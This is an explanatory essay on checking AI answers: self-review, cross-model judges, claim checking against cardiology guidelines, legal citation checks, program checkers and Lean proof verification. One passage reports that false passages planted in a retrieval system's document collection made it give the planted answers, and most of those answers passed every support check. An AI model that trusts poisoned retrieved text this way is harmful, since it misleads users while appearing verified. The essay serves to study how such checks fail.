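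Checking may work better in a fresh context, even with the same model. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text that appeared to come from someone else. Using a different model may work better still. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured a check's gain as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right before the check. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family, as one would expect if similar models make the same errors.

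### Comparing claims with documents

A model that compares an answer with a document has some evidence that it did not produce. It can still misread the document, and a detailed study of answers about heart disease shows how much this matters. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, put 160 questions about four European guidelines to a system that worked as follows:

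1. GPT-5.4 answered the question without seeing the guidelines.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into separate claims.
3. A search program found five guideline passages for each claim about the guidelines.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote any contradicted claims, and the system checked the new answer, up to three times.

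The system produced 1,920 final answers across four versions of the search, with three runs of each. Masimov and colleagues examined all 606 claims that the checker flagged in the first round to see which were wrong, and a practising doctor confirmed the errors they identified.

| Result of the audit | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Genuine error | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline, flagged by mistake | 235 |
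| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flagged claims were genuine errors. After correction, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, which Masimov and colleagues describe as a roughly tenfold reduction.

That comparison mixes two units, because 284 is a number of claims and 32 is a number of answers. The final answers contained 49 wrong claims that the checker still flagged, so the number of such claims fell about sixfold. The 284 claims also include many repeats of the same 59 errors, because the system checked each first answer with all four versions of the search.

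The rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors. In some cases the checker had rejected a correct claim, and GPT-5.4 then replaced it with a wrong one.

Neither count includes wrong claims that the checker accepted. To estimate their number, the doctor judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

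If the checker accepted 452 wrong claims and caught 284, the first answers contained about 736, and its false acceptance rate was about 61%. Adding the 49 errors that survived correction, roughly 500 wrong claims would remain, so the system would have removed about a third of the errors rather than nine tenths. The reduction would be about 60% at the low end of the range for accepted wrong claims and about 20% at the high end.

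The checker missed different errors on different runs, so repeating the check found more of them. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught between 71% and 80%. Each run cost less than two cents per question. But repeating the check also produces more false alarms, and each one is a chance for the rewriting model to make a correct claim wrong. Repeated runs are therefore safer when a person reviews the flagged claims.

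False alarms are a problem in law too. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with search tools, which raised this share by 26.2%. Its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was 55.0%, implying that only about 41% of its warnings were right. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers were hard to obtain without a commercial database.

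More elaborate arrangements of models do not necessarily catch more errors. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026), one model played three roles, arguing for a research claim from published abstracts, arguing against it, and deciding between the two sides. Separate programs then compared each claim the model had labelled as supported with the passage it had quoted. The hallucination rate by this measure was 21.7%, compared with 25.9% when the model only criticised its own work.

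The p-value for this difference was 0.61, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise in about 61% of such experiments. But the experiment covered only 40 research hypotheses, and its margins of error range from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 12, so it does not show that the roles are useless. It also had no group of unreviewed answers, so it cannot show whether either method reduced errors.

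Huang and colleagues had reached a clearer result with a simpler debate between copies of GPT-3.5. With nine responses to each mathematics problem, the debate was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common of nine separate answers.

Checking an answer against a document, even perfectly, shows only that the answer matches the document. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis planted false passages in a small system's document collection and asked it 30 questions that it had previously answered correctly. It answered none correctly, and in 14 cases it gave the planted answer. Thirteen of those 14 answers passed every check, including one for whether the text supported the answer.

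### Testing answers with programs

An ordinary program can test some answers without any model's judgement. Stechly and colleagues compared this with GPT-4's own review, using 100 examples of each of four puzzles:

- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and a program evaluates the proposed expression.
- In graph colouring, a program compares the colours at the two ends of every connection.
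- In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange blocks, and a simulator carries out the plan step by step.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions disguised.

In one condition, GPT-4 reviewed its own answer. In another, its only feedback was whether a program had marked the answer wrong. Both conditions allowed up to 15 rounds. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer, up to 15 times.

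| Puzzle | First answer | GPT-4's own review | Feedback from a program | Repeated tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Having GPT-4 review its own answers made three of the four results worse, while checking them with programs improved all four. Most of the improvement came from selecting among attempts, since GPT-4 did about as well when it wasn't told that an earlier attempt had failed. The content of the feedback also helped in Blocksworld, where the success rate rose from 60% to 87% when the simulator identified the first step that had gone wrong.

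These results also cast doubt on some earlier reports of successful self-review. Kambhampati (2024) points out in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that an external simulator did the checking in some of them.

Repeated tries work only if the check accepts almost no wrong answers. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem and the check accepts 10% of wrong answers. Over 25 independent tries, the chance that the check accepts at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. A programmer who keeps asking for new code until it passes a few tests runs this risk, because the tests cover only some inputs. A chemist who measures one suggested compound after another until a reading indicates that one dissolves runs the same risk. Both can reduce it by running a second check with different weaknesses on the accepted answer.

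A program can also be independent of the model and still test something unimportant. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a simple rule to reject malformed responses, such as those with citation markers but no text. For their smallest model, the rule reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 81% to 46% without rejecting any right answers. But nobody would have believed a response made up only of citation markers, so the rule did little to protect users from plausible mistakes.

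### Proof checking

A proof checker such as Lean is the strongest of these tests. Lean checks every step, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof, no matter how persuasive the proof looks or how many attempts the model made. Users still have to trust the theorem's formal statement, the axioms and the checking program.

The statement has to mean what people think it means. The Riemann hypothesis says that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set of zeros at the negative even numbers. If someone had mistakenly written that the real part lies between 0 and 1, Lean would have accepted a proof of a fact that mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. People can check for such mistakes because the statement and its definitions are very short compared with the 17 million lines of Claude's proof.

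The axioms matter because an author can add new ones. For example, an author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for any beyond the three standard ones. The list also reveals unfinished steps, because Lean treats their placeholder as an axiom.

The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 has passed all three kinds of scrutiny. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a more general result, covering a family of related functions, and a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines. The shorter version is much easier to study, but it is not independent evidence because it is a version of the same proof.

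Many AI proofs come without code that a computer can check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% included such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers of the other 400 or so had to judge the argument themselves or write the code.

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, so if any of the three came with code that Lean had accepted, the error must have been in the formal statement or only in the written version. The three withdrawals are also a poor guide to how many of the other manuscripts contain mistakes, since one day is too short to read hundreds of proofs carefully.

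Strict checking matters more because the model attempted so many problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372. Suppose the model had proposed a solution to every problem and 90% were wrong. About half of the solutions that passed a check as good as the chemist's laboratory test would then have been wrong.

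### Accepted answers and unchecked ones

In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, the checking programs made no mistakes, so every solution they accepted was right. The checking did not change GPT-4 itself, so an untested answer from it to a Game of 24 puzzle still had about a 5% chance of being right.

The same would be true of a model that writes proofs. Suppose it writes 1,000 proofs and 700 are right. Its developers try to translate all of them into Lean, and succeed with half of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The results are:

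- proofs that Lean accepts: 350, all of them right
- proofs without accepted code: 650, of which 350 are right, or 54%
- the next proof, before anyone tries to translate it: 70% likely to be right

Readers can fully trust the 350, but they should trust the other 650 less than before the check, because a failed translation is weak evidence of a mistake. If the developers had picked the 350 at random and not tried to translate the others, the missing code would not be evidence either way, and the figure for the 650 would still be 70%.

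The developers could try to raise the 70% by training the model on the proofs that Lean accepted. To find out whether this worked for proofs that nobody translates into Lean, they would have to check a random sample of new proofs, including those that are hard to translate.
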